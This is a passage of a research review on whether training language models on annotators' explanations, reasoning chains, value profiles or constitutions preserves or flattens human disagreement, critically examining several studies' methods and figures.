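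They scored the results in three ways. Label accuracy is how often the model's label matched its annotator's. For classifier confidence, they trained a classifier on the human annotations, gave it 20 of the model's outputs, and measured the average probability it assigned to the right annotator. Human annotations score about 0.95, and chance is 0.25. For the third score, a judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared a single output with the four human annotations of the same item and picked the most similar annotation. Chance is again 0.25.

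After ordinary fine-tuning, the researchers added a stage called cross-annotator preference optimization (CAPO). It shows an adapter two human responses to the same item, one from its own annotator ($z^+$) and one from another annotator ($z^-$), and minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(z^+) - g(z^-)\,]\big)$$

where $g(z)$ is the increase in the log-probability of response $z$ since fine-tuning, $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the adapter's own annotator becomes more likely relative to the other. On VariErr, the two responses always had the same label, so this stage mainly taught each adapter how its annotator explains things.

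| Method, VariErr | Label accuracy, Qwen3 | Classifier confidence, Qwen3 | Judge accuracy, Qwen3 | Label accuracy, Llama | Classifier confidence, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no examples | 0.472 | 0.239 | 0.237 | 0.315 | 0.258 |
| Untrained, 50 examples in prompt | 0.535 | 0.344 | 0.265 | 0.380 | 0.295 |
| One shared adapter | 0.632 | 0.312 | 0.263 | 0.575 | 0.256 |
| Separate adapters | 0.638 | 0.845 | 0.300 | 0.512 | 0.909 |
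| Separate adapters, then CAPO | 0.627 | 0.867 | 0.328 | 0.512 | 0.924 |

CAPO is designed to make the adapters differ, so its results are poor evidence of what training on explanations does by itself. Ordinary fine-tuning of separate adapters is the fairer test, and it accounts for nearly all of the rise in classifier confidence.

Even so, the judge could barely match single outputs to annotators. It picked the right annotator for 120 of the 400 outputs from the fine-tuned Qwen3 adapters, compared with about 100 expected from guessing. It did far better on R2, where it was right 51% of the time.

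Two people also judged whether each generated explanation for 50 VariErr items made sense for the annotator it imitated. One approved 43.5% of the explanations from the fine-tuned adapters and 27% of those from prompting. The other approved nearly equal shares, 45.5% and 45%.

### Recognisable text and different verdicts

The separate Qwen3 adapters matched their own annotators' labels 63.8% of the time, about as often as another human annotator would have. Two people responding to the same training item gave the same label in 1,736 of 2,816 pairings (62%).

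A model that ignored the annotators' differences could do better than either. Given how the four votes split on VariErr's items (unanimously on 44%, three to one on 29%), always giving the most popular label would match an average of

$$0.44 \times 1 + 0.29 \times 0.75 + 0.27 \times 0.5 \approx 79\%$$

of the annotators' labels. An accuracy of 63.8% is compatible with four adapters that often disagree and with four that nearly always agree. The bounds from the theory of one target per annotator don't help either, because errors of 36% in both models leave room for any amount of disagreement between them.

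The shared adapter's results support the same point. With Qwen3, its label accuracy was almost equal to that of the separate adapters, although the classifier could barely identify which annotator the shared adapter was imitating. With Llama, the shared adapter was more accurate (57.5%) than the separate adapters (51.2%). About half of VariErr's labels are neutral, so a model that always answered "neutral" would do roughly as well as Llama's separate adapters. The shared adapter was trained on about four times as many examples as each separate adapter, and this seems to have mattered at least as much for predicting labels as using the right annotator's examples.

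Adapters can be easy to tell apart even when they agree, because annotators word the same reason differently. When the first sentence leaves something out, annotator 0 tends to write about what "the context" mentions, while annotator 1 tends to write "not clear", annotator 2 "we do not know", and annotator 3 "no info". Four adapters that had learned only these phrases would be easy to identify from 20 outputs, but they could all answer neutral every time.

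Similarly, when Chen and colleagues gave an untrained Qwen3 a written description of each annotator on R2, the descriptions changed how the model wrote without improving its verdicts. Classifier confidence rose from 0.248 to 0.649, while the share of exactly correct scores fell from 29.2% to 27.8%.

Chen and colleagues checked whether obvious markers of style explain how recognisable the human annotators are. They removed everything from the embeddings that a linear model could predict from features such as length, punctuation and hedging words, and the classifier still named the right annotator for 98% of groups. But those features don't include set phrases, and the embeddings include the label, so an annotator's set phrases or preference for one label could still help to identify them. The researchers therefore interpret classifier confidence as reflecting a mixture of reasoning and writing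 habits.

Letting CAPO contrast responses with different labels made the adapters easier to tell apart, but they matched their annotators' verdicts less often. Qwen3's classifier confidence rose to 0.918, while its label accuracy fell to 57.5%. Measuring only how distinguishable the adapters were would have made this look like a better record of the annotators' differences.

R2 provides firmer evidence that differences in verdicts can survive. Its annotators used the scale very differently: one gave low scores to 59% of the question pairs, and another gave high scores to 79%. The two who were furthest apart differed by an average of 4.17 points. Qwen3's separate adapters missed their own annotators' scores by an average of 1.48 points. If the adapters for those two people made errors of that typical size, they must have differed from each other by an average of at least

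$$4.17 - 1.48 - 1.48 \approx 1.2 \text{ points}$$

because any smaller distance between them would require larger errors. Separate adapters also predicted R2 scores better than the shared adapter, although each had only a quarter of the data. The average error was 1.48 points compared with 1.62 for Qwen3, and 1.54 compared with 2.05 for Llama.

Separate training kept at least some of the disagreement where annotators differed greatly and consistently. But that disagreement may have little to do with their reasons. A habit of giving high or low scores is visible in the scores themselves, so adapters trained on scores alone would probably have learned it too.

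### The missing adapters trained on labels alone

Chen and colleagues report no adapters trained on labels alone, in either the main text or the appendices. They also don't report how often two adapters chose the same label, either for adapters that learned from different annotators or for adapters that learned from the same one. Without those figures, nobody can calculate the annotator gap.

The study's code repository, MaiNLP's *CAPO*, includes outputs as well as code, according to its description. If the outputs include the adapters' answers to the test items, counting how often different annotators' adapters give the same answer would be quick. Adapters trained on labels alone would have to be trained, but this would be a small job, since fine-tuning took about half an hour per setting on one graphics processor.

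Such adapters might learn the labels better than the existing ones did. VariErr's explanations average 14 words and could crowd out the labels during training, as longer rationales did in Shi and colleagues' experiments. If so, the existing adapters' verdicts would stay closer to the pretrained model's defaults. They would then agree more often because the adapters had learned less about their annotators' verdicts, even if their explanations sounded different.

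### From 70.5 to 93.9

Sarumi and colleagues seem to supply the missing comparison. On VariErr, they report a macro-F1 of 70.5 without explanations, and 92.3 and 93.9 for two systems with them. Macro-F1 is the average, over the three labels, of a score that is lowered by both missed labels and false ones. They conclude that modelling explanations substantially improves predictions of each annotator's labels.

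The way the systems work makes it doubtful that explanations help a model learn annotators' differences. Explanations would help if they led to almost perfect predictions for four people who often disagree, since those predictions would have to reproduce most of the disagreements.

Both systems begin with a classifier that takes in the item and numbers representing the annotator's identity and demographics. A second model then writes the explanation. In the first system, the explanation model's prompt includes the annotator's actual labels during training and the classifier's probabilities at test time. In the other system, a small network passes the classifier's internal representation of the item and annotator to the explanation model.

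Training on explanations could not have improved the classifier in either system. In the first, the explanation loss had no way to adjust the classifier, and in the second, the researchers froze the classifier. If the reported labels came from the classifier, something other than explanations produced the gain. If they came from the model that writes explanations, Sarumi and colleagues must have extracted them in a further step that they don't describe.

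In one of their published examples, the two sources conflict. The first system copied the classifier's probabilities into its explanation, and they were higher for neutral (0.55) than for contradiction (0.25). But the reasoning in the explanation supported contradiction, as the annotator's had.

The score of 70.5 is also a poor baseline. It comes from an earlier system that Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2025) presented in *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*. That system used ready-made embeddings rather than a fine-tuned language model, and they suggested that fine-tuning one could improve the results significantly. The newer classifier uses a fine-tuned language model, so the two systems differ in at least two ways.

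The earlier results are also strange. Four of the five variants scored exactly 70.5, and another table in the paper lists the same values as error rates, for which lower is better. In the competition's own scoring, all five variants had an error rate of 0.35, slightly worse than the 0.34 from always predicting each annotator's most common label.

The later scores look even less plausible when compared with the result of the competition's best system on VariErr. In *twinhter at LeWiDi-2025*, Nguyen and Dang (2025) gave their model the annotator's own explanation of each test item as part of the input, and reached an error rate of 0.12. The competition checked each of the three possible labels separately, so choosing one wrong label usually counted as two errors out of three. An error rate of 0.12 therefore means about 18% of the predictions were wrong.

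Sarumi and colleagues report that systems that predicted the label without seeing the annotator's explanation were wrong only about 8% of the time. Such scores would be easy to achieve if the systems had received the annotators' true labels during testing, but the researchers say they used the classifier's probabilities instead. The test set has just 50 items, though chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. I would not use these figures as evidence about explanations until someone reproduces them with a matched baseline.

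Nguyen and Dang's result instead bears on how much an explanation reveals about its label. Their model also received the annotators' demographic details, and they didn't test the explanations separately, but those details alone could hardly have cut the error rate from 0.34 to 0.12. When an explanation nearly implies its label, a model that learns to write the explanation may only be relearning the label in other words, without learning anything more about the annotator's rule.

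None of these studies directly tests whether training on explanations preserves the annotators' differences. A direct test would train models on the same annotators' data with and without explanations, then count how often the models' verdicts match.

### Describing a person's values in words

Explanations could also be used to write a *value profile*, a short, general description of how a person judges. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), one language model writes the profile from some of a person's ratings, and a second model uses the profile to predict how that person rated other items. The second model is the same for everyone, so only the profile differs between people.

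The researchers measured how much the profile helps by comparing prediction losses. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual rating. The information in a profile is the amount by which it lowers this loss, compared with a model that knows nothing about the person. Dividing by the reduction achieved with the example ratings themselves gives the share of the information that the profile preserves:

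$$\text{share preserved} = \frac{\text{loss with no information} - \text{loss with profile}}{\text{loss with no information} - \text{loss with example ratings}}$$

On four large datasets, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved over 70% of the predictive information in the example ratings, which is not the same as predicting 70% of people's judgments. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the loss is 1.00 with no information, 0.90 with the example ratings and 0.93 with the profile. The profile preserves 70% of the information, though neither source improves the predictions much.

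The datasets cover political opinions, hate speech, toxic chatbot replies and moral judgments. For moral judgments, the researchers treated each value, right or duty as a separate "annotator", so those results show how well a profile captures a stated principle, not a person. Profiles were more informative than demographics in every dataset that had both, except the one on political opinions, where party and ideology are strong predictors.

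Changing the written profile can change the shared model's verdict. Asked whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine, the model gave "immoral" a probability of 94% with a profile that put the collective good first, and "moral" 92% with one that stressed individual liberty. Sorensen and colleagues picked examples like this by searching for the profiles whose predictions differed most, so the predictions for typical pairs of profiles would be closer together.

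Profiles also lose up to 30% of the useful information in a person's ratings, and a model that receives only the profile can't reproduce the differences that depended on that information. Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into groups that shared one profile. For toxic chatbot replies and political opinions, just two groups preserved 60% and 51% of the information, respectively, and eight groups gave predictions about as good as individual profiles did. Grouping worked less well on hate speech and moral judgments, either because the variation there is harder to sort into types or because the method missed the best groups.

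The language model infers the values in these profiles from people's ratings, not from their own reasons. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values could fit the same ratings and that the choice among them may be arbitrary. People's explanations might rule out some of these sets.

Chen and colleagues tried something close to this by having each small model write annotator profiles from 50 labels with explanations. With Qwen3 on VariErr, the profiles raised label accuracy only from 47.2% to 49.2%, and classifier confidence stayed at chance level. The profiles may have helped so little because they were so similar. All four include an instruction to choose neutral when the text lacks the necessary information, and describe a strict annotator who wants clear support before accepting an entailment. The annotators themselves had chosen the same label only about 62% of the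 time.

A stronger model might have written more distinctive profiles. In Sorensen and colleagues' experiments, Gemini's profiles gave a significant benefit on toxic chatbot replies, but those from two smaller models did not. Sorensen and colleagues also trained the model that read the profiles, whereas Chen and colleagues gave theirs to a model they had not trained. Still, the VariErr profiles show that summarizing people's reasons can make them sound more alike than their verdicts were.

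## Does reasoning before a verdict narrow the range of answers?

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Unlike the annotators' explanations in VariErr and LiveNLI, this reasoning adds no information about any annotator, but it can change the model's answer.

Experiments on self-generated reasoning therefore don't test training on rationales. They are still relevant because developers may let a model trained on one annotator's data reason before each verdict, and that reasoning could erase differences that the training had preserved.

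### One reasoning model per voter

In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss election candidates, six German parties and 21 American voters. Each model learned by reinforcement learning to write a short argument about a policy question and then answer it. The model was rewarded for matching the person's or party's answer, and for format and length, but not for giving an argument that resembled their own reasons.

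Before training, Llama 3.1 8B rejected the statement that it isn't a big problem if some people have more of a chance in life than others. Its stated reason was that everyone deserves an equal shot. After training on one right-wing voter's answers, it accepted the statement, giving as its reason that some inequality is needed to reward hard work, though the voter's own reason may have been quite different.

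The models were closer to the centre of a map of Swiss politics than the candidates they imitated. Right-wing candidates' models shifted left on average, and the others shifted right. This looks like convergence, and Berdoz and colleagues suspect that the base model caused it, partly because starting the training with conservative arguments produced a similar shift.

Ordinary errors could have the same effect. Suppose a candidate takes the left-wing side of every yes-or-no question and the model gets a random 30% of them wrong. The model then takes the left-wing side 70% of the time and the right-wing side 30%, which puts it 40% as far from the centre as the candidate. The map also includes no models trained on the same answers without reasoning, so it can't show whether reasoning contributed to the shift.

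### The same model with reasoning on and off

Qwen3 models can answer with or without a chain of thought, using the same weights. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two of them on 1,171 problems, eight times in each mode. Two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks). On science questions with four options, the smaller model's wrong answers matched 77% of the time with reasoning and 65% without. On 500 mathematics problems, it produced 339 distinct answers with reasoning and 522 without.

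Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two modes failed on different problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes made at least two errors, and the result held in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems.

When reasoning makes each model's answers more consistent, two models can agree more often or less often. Suppose two moderation models independently decide whether to remove a disputed post, and reasoning makes each always give its more common verdict. If both removed the post 60% of the time before reasoning, their rate of agreement rises from 52% to 100%. If one removed it 60% of the time and the other 40%, their rate of agreement falls from 48% to zero.

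Switching reasoning off may not restore variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the answers of models trained to reason were just as uniform when the models were made to answer directly as when they reasoned first, and attributes the loss of variety to training. Their direct answers to mathematics problems varied more by one measure, but the extra variety came from wrong answers, which are what Althoubi counted.

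The effect may also depend on whether a model was trained to reason or only prompted to. On factual questions, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that reasoning made models trained for it, such as GPT-5, more consistently correct. For Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to reason, it mainly made the responses more varied.

### Predicting how people will split

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning helps a model predict disagreement among annotators. Their five datasets covered hate speech, preferences between chatbot answers, and three kinds of emotion in online posts. The models were given the annotation guidelines and told to consider possible disagreement, then estimated the share of annotators who would give a positive label.

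If that share is $p$, the variance of the annotators' labels is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when they split evenly. One measure is the correlation between this variance and the variance implied by the model's estimates, which tests whether the model can identify the items annotators disagree on. The other is the average gap between the estimated and actual shares. Both are needed because an estimate of 20% when the true share is 80% gives the correct variance despite being off by 60 points.

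The 60 set-ups combined five model sizes, three kinds of reasoning, prompts with and without examples, and two ways of obtaining the estimate. Asking for a percentage worked much better than sampling ten labels, so the main results use percentages. The three kinds of reasoning were:

- ordinary chat models answering directly
- the same models with a chain of thought
- DeepSeek-R1 models, whose reasoning comes from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code

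On items where at least a third of the annotators dissented, the R1 models came closer to the human split than their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of 50 comparisons. A chain of thought helped the ordinary models in 70%. Averaging the published gaps over model sizes and datasets gives a less one-sided picture:

| Model | Average gap, no examples | Average gap, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, direct answer | 0.26 | 0.24 |
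| Ordinary, chain of thought | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 family | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Without examples, the R1 models did slightly better than ordinary models that answered directly, so reasoning itself can't be what hurt them. All of these gaps are also large, given that the true share on these items lies between a third and two thirds. A model that always answered 50% would never be off by more than 0.17.

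On randomly chosen items, where annotators mostly agreed, the R1 models had the smaller gap in 62% of comparisons. They may give more extreme estimates, which would help when people agree and hurt when they don't. Making them reason for longer did not significantly improve their results on the disputed items.

To look for an explanation, Ni and colleagues examined a small sample of items on which DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 gave different predictions. In 85% of cases, R1's reasoning focused on the guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them in the same way, while V3's considered people's different backgrounds. They suggest that training on problems with one right answer encourages reasoning like R1's.

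That is plausible, but a few cases chosen because the models differed can't establish the cause. Four of the five R1 models are also distilled, meaning DeepSeek trained them to imitate the largest model's output without further reinforcement learning. The R1 family dates from early 2025, so newer reasoning models may behave differently.

Tests on newer models have had mixed results. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, imitate 52 Koreans shopping for instant noodles. The average distance from the human answers (0 means identical) rose from 0.264 without reasoning to 0.286 with free-form reasoning and 0.290 with structured reasoning. They suggest that writing a reason commits the model to a single justification.

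In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), however, reasoning brought the spread of simulated survey answers closer to the human spread. Gemma 4's variance rose from 83% to 93% of the human variance. But in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), reasoning made Qwen3-8B's research ideas less varied and increased their total variation distance from human ideas from 0.38 to 0.59.

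Xu and Jurgens call the evidence mixed, which still seems right. Annotators' own data helped more reliably than reasoning did. A small model that Ni and colleagues fine-tuned on human labels had an average gap of 0.16 on the disputed items, smaller than any gap in the table.

### What happens when two models read the same reasoning?

In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave one model the reasoning that another had written. They used seven open reasoning models and about 4,600 language inference items, each labelled by 100 people. If the reasoning determines the answer, models that read the same reasoning should give similar answers.

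The source of the reasoning accounted for about 99% of the variation in the accuracy of the top answer, and the model reading it accounted for almost none. On the MNLI items, however, the reading model accounted for 83% of the variation in how far the probabilities were from the human labels, and 71% of the variation in how well their ranking of the labels matched the human one.

Most of the text's influence appeared near the end of the reasoning. When Chen, Hu and colleagues cut each MNLI chain of thought into ten parts, the text accounted for 9% of the variation in accuracy after six parts, 65% after nine and over 99% after all ten. Reasoning often ends by stating its conclusion, so the second model may simply have copied the answer.

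If a model writes its reasoning before its verdict, the verdict will probably follow the conclusion of that reasoning. Training that changes how the model reasons could then change its verdicts. But if models trained on different annotators all still make the same argument, their verdicts will match too.

The models' label probabilities also moved closer to the human labels after reasoning in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset. This seems to conflict with the idea that reasoning flattens disagreement, but the result is hard to interpret because of how Chen, Hu and colleagues calculated the probabilities. They divided each label's raw score by the total, so scores of 20, 15 and 10 become 44%, 33% and 22%. The usual softmax formula would give the top label over 99%, so their method can make a nearly certain model look undecided. They report that softmax gave consistent results for the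 split between text and model.

### Do different models agree more after reasoning?

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 on 100 moral scenarios, with reasoning on and off (low and minimal for Gemini). Overall agreement among the models hardly changed. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows more than two judges, was 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it.

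Without reasoning, the models split on 21 scenarios. With reasoning, the average number of agreeing pairs on these scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. But Madur selected them because the models had disagreed. Some of those splits were probably due to chance and would tend to disappear on a second attempt, even without reasoning. With reasoning, the models also split on four of the 79 scenarios where they had been unanimous. Across both groups, agreement between pairs rose only from about 90% to 91%.

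Reasoning before answering changed the verdict in only 1% to 9% of scenarios, but it changed the ethical framework that a model named for its answer in 9% to 19%. Claude averaged 33 tokens of reasoning and Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639, so this was a weak test for some models.

Models can also disagree more when they deliberate longer. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), reasoning models agreed on only 24.6% of the scenarios that prompted the most self-checking. Difficult scenarios probably cause both the checking and the disagreement.

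A much larger rise in agreement comes from Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*. They put 169 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models, first alone and then with a report that an automated system had compiled from a medical reference source. They measured the spread of answers by entropy:

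$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of models choosing option $k$. Entropy is zero when all the models agree. The median fell from 0.48 to 0.13, and 0.13 is the value when 33 of 34 models choose one option. The published mean fell less, from 0.50 to 0.40, although the paper's separate figures for its two question sets imply about 0.31.

Some of this agreement came from better answers, since the average share of models that were right rose from 74% to 81%. But the most popular answer was also wrong on more questions, up from 16 to 20. On 11 questions, agreement on a wrong answer increased. Farajiamiri and colleagues warn that strong agreement does not guarantee correctness.

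All 34 models read the same report on each question, so the study doesn't isolate reasoning. It is closer to the experiment in which models read each other's chains of thought. A shared text made the models' answers more alike, and it could mislead all of them at once.

### Models that exchange reasons

Models can also exchange reasons, as people do when they deliberate. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate who was to blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. They chose posts that commenters had disagreed about most. In parallel debates, two models answered independently, read each other's verdicts and explanations, and answered again, for up to four rounds.

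| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% |

The published figures for Claude and Gemini add up to 103%, so at least one is wrong. For the other two pairs, debate resolved 72% and 63% of the initial disagreements.

When GPT reached consensus with another model, the other model had usually adopted GPT's verdict. GPT changed its first verdict in 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini, while Claude changed its first verdict in 28% of its debates with GPT and Gemini did so in 41%.

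This reversed when the models took turns. When GPT answered after seeing Claude's verdict, nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round. When Claude answered second, only about 40% did, fewer than when neither had seen the other's answer. With all three models taking turns, almost every debate ended in consensus. Whether the models took turns, and in what order, greatly affected how much they converged on the same disputes.

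The models' stated values converged along with their verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen used another model to list up to five values in each explanation. In parallel debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, the overlap between the two models' values grew by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% in debates where they never agreed. One model's reasons may have persuaded the other, or the model that changed its verdict may have written a justification to suit the new one. Each message contained both a verdict and an explanation, so the debates don't show which happened. None of the three models was a reasoning model, and newer models that reason before each turn may respond differently.

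## Do principles drawn from people's reasons produce different models?

The models discussed so far were trained on people's explanations of particular verdicts. Developers can also turn such reasons into general principles and train a model on those. Principles could extend an annotator's views to more cases than labels do, but most methods pool everyone's reasons into one constitution, which may leave out views that only some annotators hold.

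Anthropic introduced this kind of training, Constitutional AI, in 2022. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, then trains on the rewritten versions. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that fits a principle better. These AI verdicts replace human ones in further training.

### Guessing principles from bare choices

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run the process backwards. They start from people's choices between two answers and look for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce those choices:

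1. A language model reads a pair of answers, sees which one the person chose, and proposes principles that could explain the choice.
2. A program groups similar principles into clusters.
3. It keeps one principle from each cluster, picked at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair, voting for one answer or marking the principle as irrelevant.
5. The program drops principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes.

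In one test, Findeis and colleagues reversed the choices in a dataset of human preferences, so that the answer most people disliked counted as the better one. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution, and with 66% on new pairs when it was given a constitution derived from 65 of the reversed choices.

The researchers also wrote personal constitutions for two people with different tastes, using only nine choices from one and twelve from the other. Each constitution improved the model's predictions for its own user but transferred poorly to the other. The same was true of constitutions for two groups born in different regions, one of which apparently favoured concise answers and the other more detailed ones. In these cases the researchers had too little data for a separate test set, so some principles may reflect chance patterns in a few choices. Still, written principles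 can evidently preserve differences between people, at least when nobody pools the data.

The weakness is in the first step, because the language model's principles are guesses about why the annotators chose as they did. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the same choices equally well, and that they can't tell whether the annotators followed any of them.

### Starting from annotators' written reasons

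*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) introduces Grounded Constitutional AI, a method that replaces the guess with the annotator's own explanation. The paper illustrates the problem with an item from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people compare two chatbot answers and explain their preference.

A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer apologises for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other, longer answer offers help, explains that it doesn't understand "flurk" and "glooben", and asks for more context. The annotator preferred the longer answer.

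Several principles would fit that choice, such as giving more detail or naming the exact words that are unclear. The annotator's reason was tone. The first answer seemed a little snarky, and asking for English seemed dismissive. These principles all lead to the same choice on this item, but they would lead to different choices between a short, warm answer and a long, curt one. A model trained on the wrong principle would then choose the curt answer, which this annotator would dislike.

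The method has four steps:

1. **Rewriting.** A language model turns each reason into one or more general principles. An annotator who liked an answer's "more structured and detailed plan" becomes the source of a principle about providing clear and detailed plans.
2. **Clustering.** A program merges principles whose embeddings are similar enough. The number of clusters depends on the data, whereas Findeis and colleagues fixed it in advance.
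3. **Summarising.** A language model condenses the five principles nearest the centre of each cluster into one.
4. **Scoring and selecting.** A language model applies each summary to the original pairs, and the program keeps the summaries with the highest scores:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{correct votes}}{\text{pairs where the principle is relevant} + 9}$$

The 9 lowers the score of principles that are rarely relevant.

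Only half of the finished constitution comes from this procedure. The other half comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people described how AI should behave in general. Bell and colleagues added these statements because annotators comparing everyday answers seldom mention dangers that a well-behaved chatbot has already learned to avoid. They split each statement into separate principles, clustered these principles with a method meant to keep distinct groups of values represented, and favoured clusters whose members were most alike.

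For comparison, the inverse method was run on the same HelpSteer2 preferences without the reasons. Each method produced a constitution of ten principles. All ten in the inverse constitution concern clarity, detail, politeness or relevance. The grounded constitution also includes "Avoid providing false or harmful information to anyone" and a principle about acting impartially and ethically.

### Which constitution did people prefer?

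Fifty-one people recruited online read both constitutions. They chose one for themselves and one for governing AI across the United States, and rated both on three qualities.

| Question | Grounded ahead | Inverse ahead | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Governing AI in the US | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Coherence | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Acceptable to a diverse community | 25 | 10 | 16 |

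A margin of 41 to 10 is very unlikely to be chance, but it disappeared when 50 other people rated individual principles without seeing the full lists. The inverse principles then scored slightly higher on average on all nine questions, though most of the differences were within the margin of error. They were rated clearly fairer, at 4.33 out of 5 against 4.08.

Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation is that nobody objects to "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer" on its own, and that people have to see the whole list to notice that it has no principle about harm.

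The HelpSteer2 reasons explain little of any difference between the models. Participants who mentioned safety, ethics or fairness always preferred the grounded constitution, and those themes are much more common in the PRISM statements than in the HelpSteer2 reasons. Words related to fairness appear in 11.5% of the PRISM statements and 0.7% of the reasons. Words related to safety appear in 10.7% of the statements and 2.5% of the reasons.

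The paper doesn't label which grounded principles came from HelpSteer2 and which from PRISM, but their wording gives some indication. Five concern style and presentation, such as matching a requested tone or giving step-by-step instructions, much like the reasons in HelpSteer2. The other five concern accuracy, kindness, harm, impartiality and intelligence, and resemble PRISM's general statements.

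### Two constitutions, two trained models

Bell and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution, both starting from Mistral-7B. The training prompts came from ALERT, a collection of requests designed to provoke unsafe answers. For 2,000 of them, a model wrote an answer, criticised it using a randomly chosen principle and revised it. For another stage, GPT-4.1 mini compared two answers to each of 4,000 prompts, again using a randomly chosen principle.

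The two models scored almost the same on standard benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the grounded model answered 62.4% of questions correctly and the inverse model 62.1%. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the grounded model scored 42.3% and the inverse model 42.7%.

The researchers also read the models' answers to 100 ALERT prompts and tagged the themes in each.

| Theme in the answer | Grounded model | Inverse model |
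|---|---|---|
| Reducing harm or redirecting the user | 75% | 37% |
| Harmless resources and advice | 66% | 39% |
| Encouraging ethical behaviour | 42% | 16% |
| Opposing discrimination | 29% | 19% |
| Harmful or violent suggestions | 11% | 37% |
| False or misleading information | 0% | 7% |

These differences are large for two models with the same benchmark scores, but they probably have little to do with people's reasons. Given two answers to a dangerous request, a principle that rewards detail may well favour the more dangerous one, while a principle about harm favours the safer one. The principle about harm most likely came from PRISM.

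A third model, trained on principles from the HelpSteer2 reasons alone, would have shown how much the reasons contributed. That comparison would also need matching methods, because the researchers clustered and condensed the principles differently for the two constitutions. The experiment clearly shows that changing the constitution alters a model's answers, but it can't show whether reasons make different annotators' models more alike, because each constitution pools many annotators.

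### The public's constitution and the company's

An earlier project compared constitutions from two groups of people. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 Americans to propose rules for an AI chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Huang, Liao and colleagues turned the votes into a constitution and trained a model on it (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

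Participants cast 38,252 votes. After removing duplicates, nonsense and unsuitable entries, the researchers had 275 statements. A program sorted participants into two opinion groups according to their votes, and gave each statement a score:

$$\text{consensus} = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group A}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group B})$$

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. The score multiplies the two groups' estimated levels of support, and neither can exceed 100%, so every statement that passed had the estimated support of at least 72% of each group, or about 85% of each if support was equal. A statement with 95% support in one group and 40% in the other would score 0.38 and fail.

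*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this a kind of majority rule. It's stricter than that, because neither group, even the larger one, could get a principle into the constitution against the other's opposition. The public constitution records what the two groups had in common, and the researchers did not train a model on either group's own views.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. Some overlap was likely because Anthropic's principles had inspired seven of the 21 statements the researchers supplied to start the voting.

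Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They used the same pretraining, prompts and random seeds for both, so chance in training is less of a worry than in most comparisons.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
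| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
| Match with Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every group | Higher for every group |

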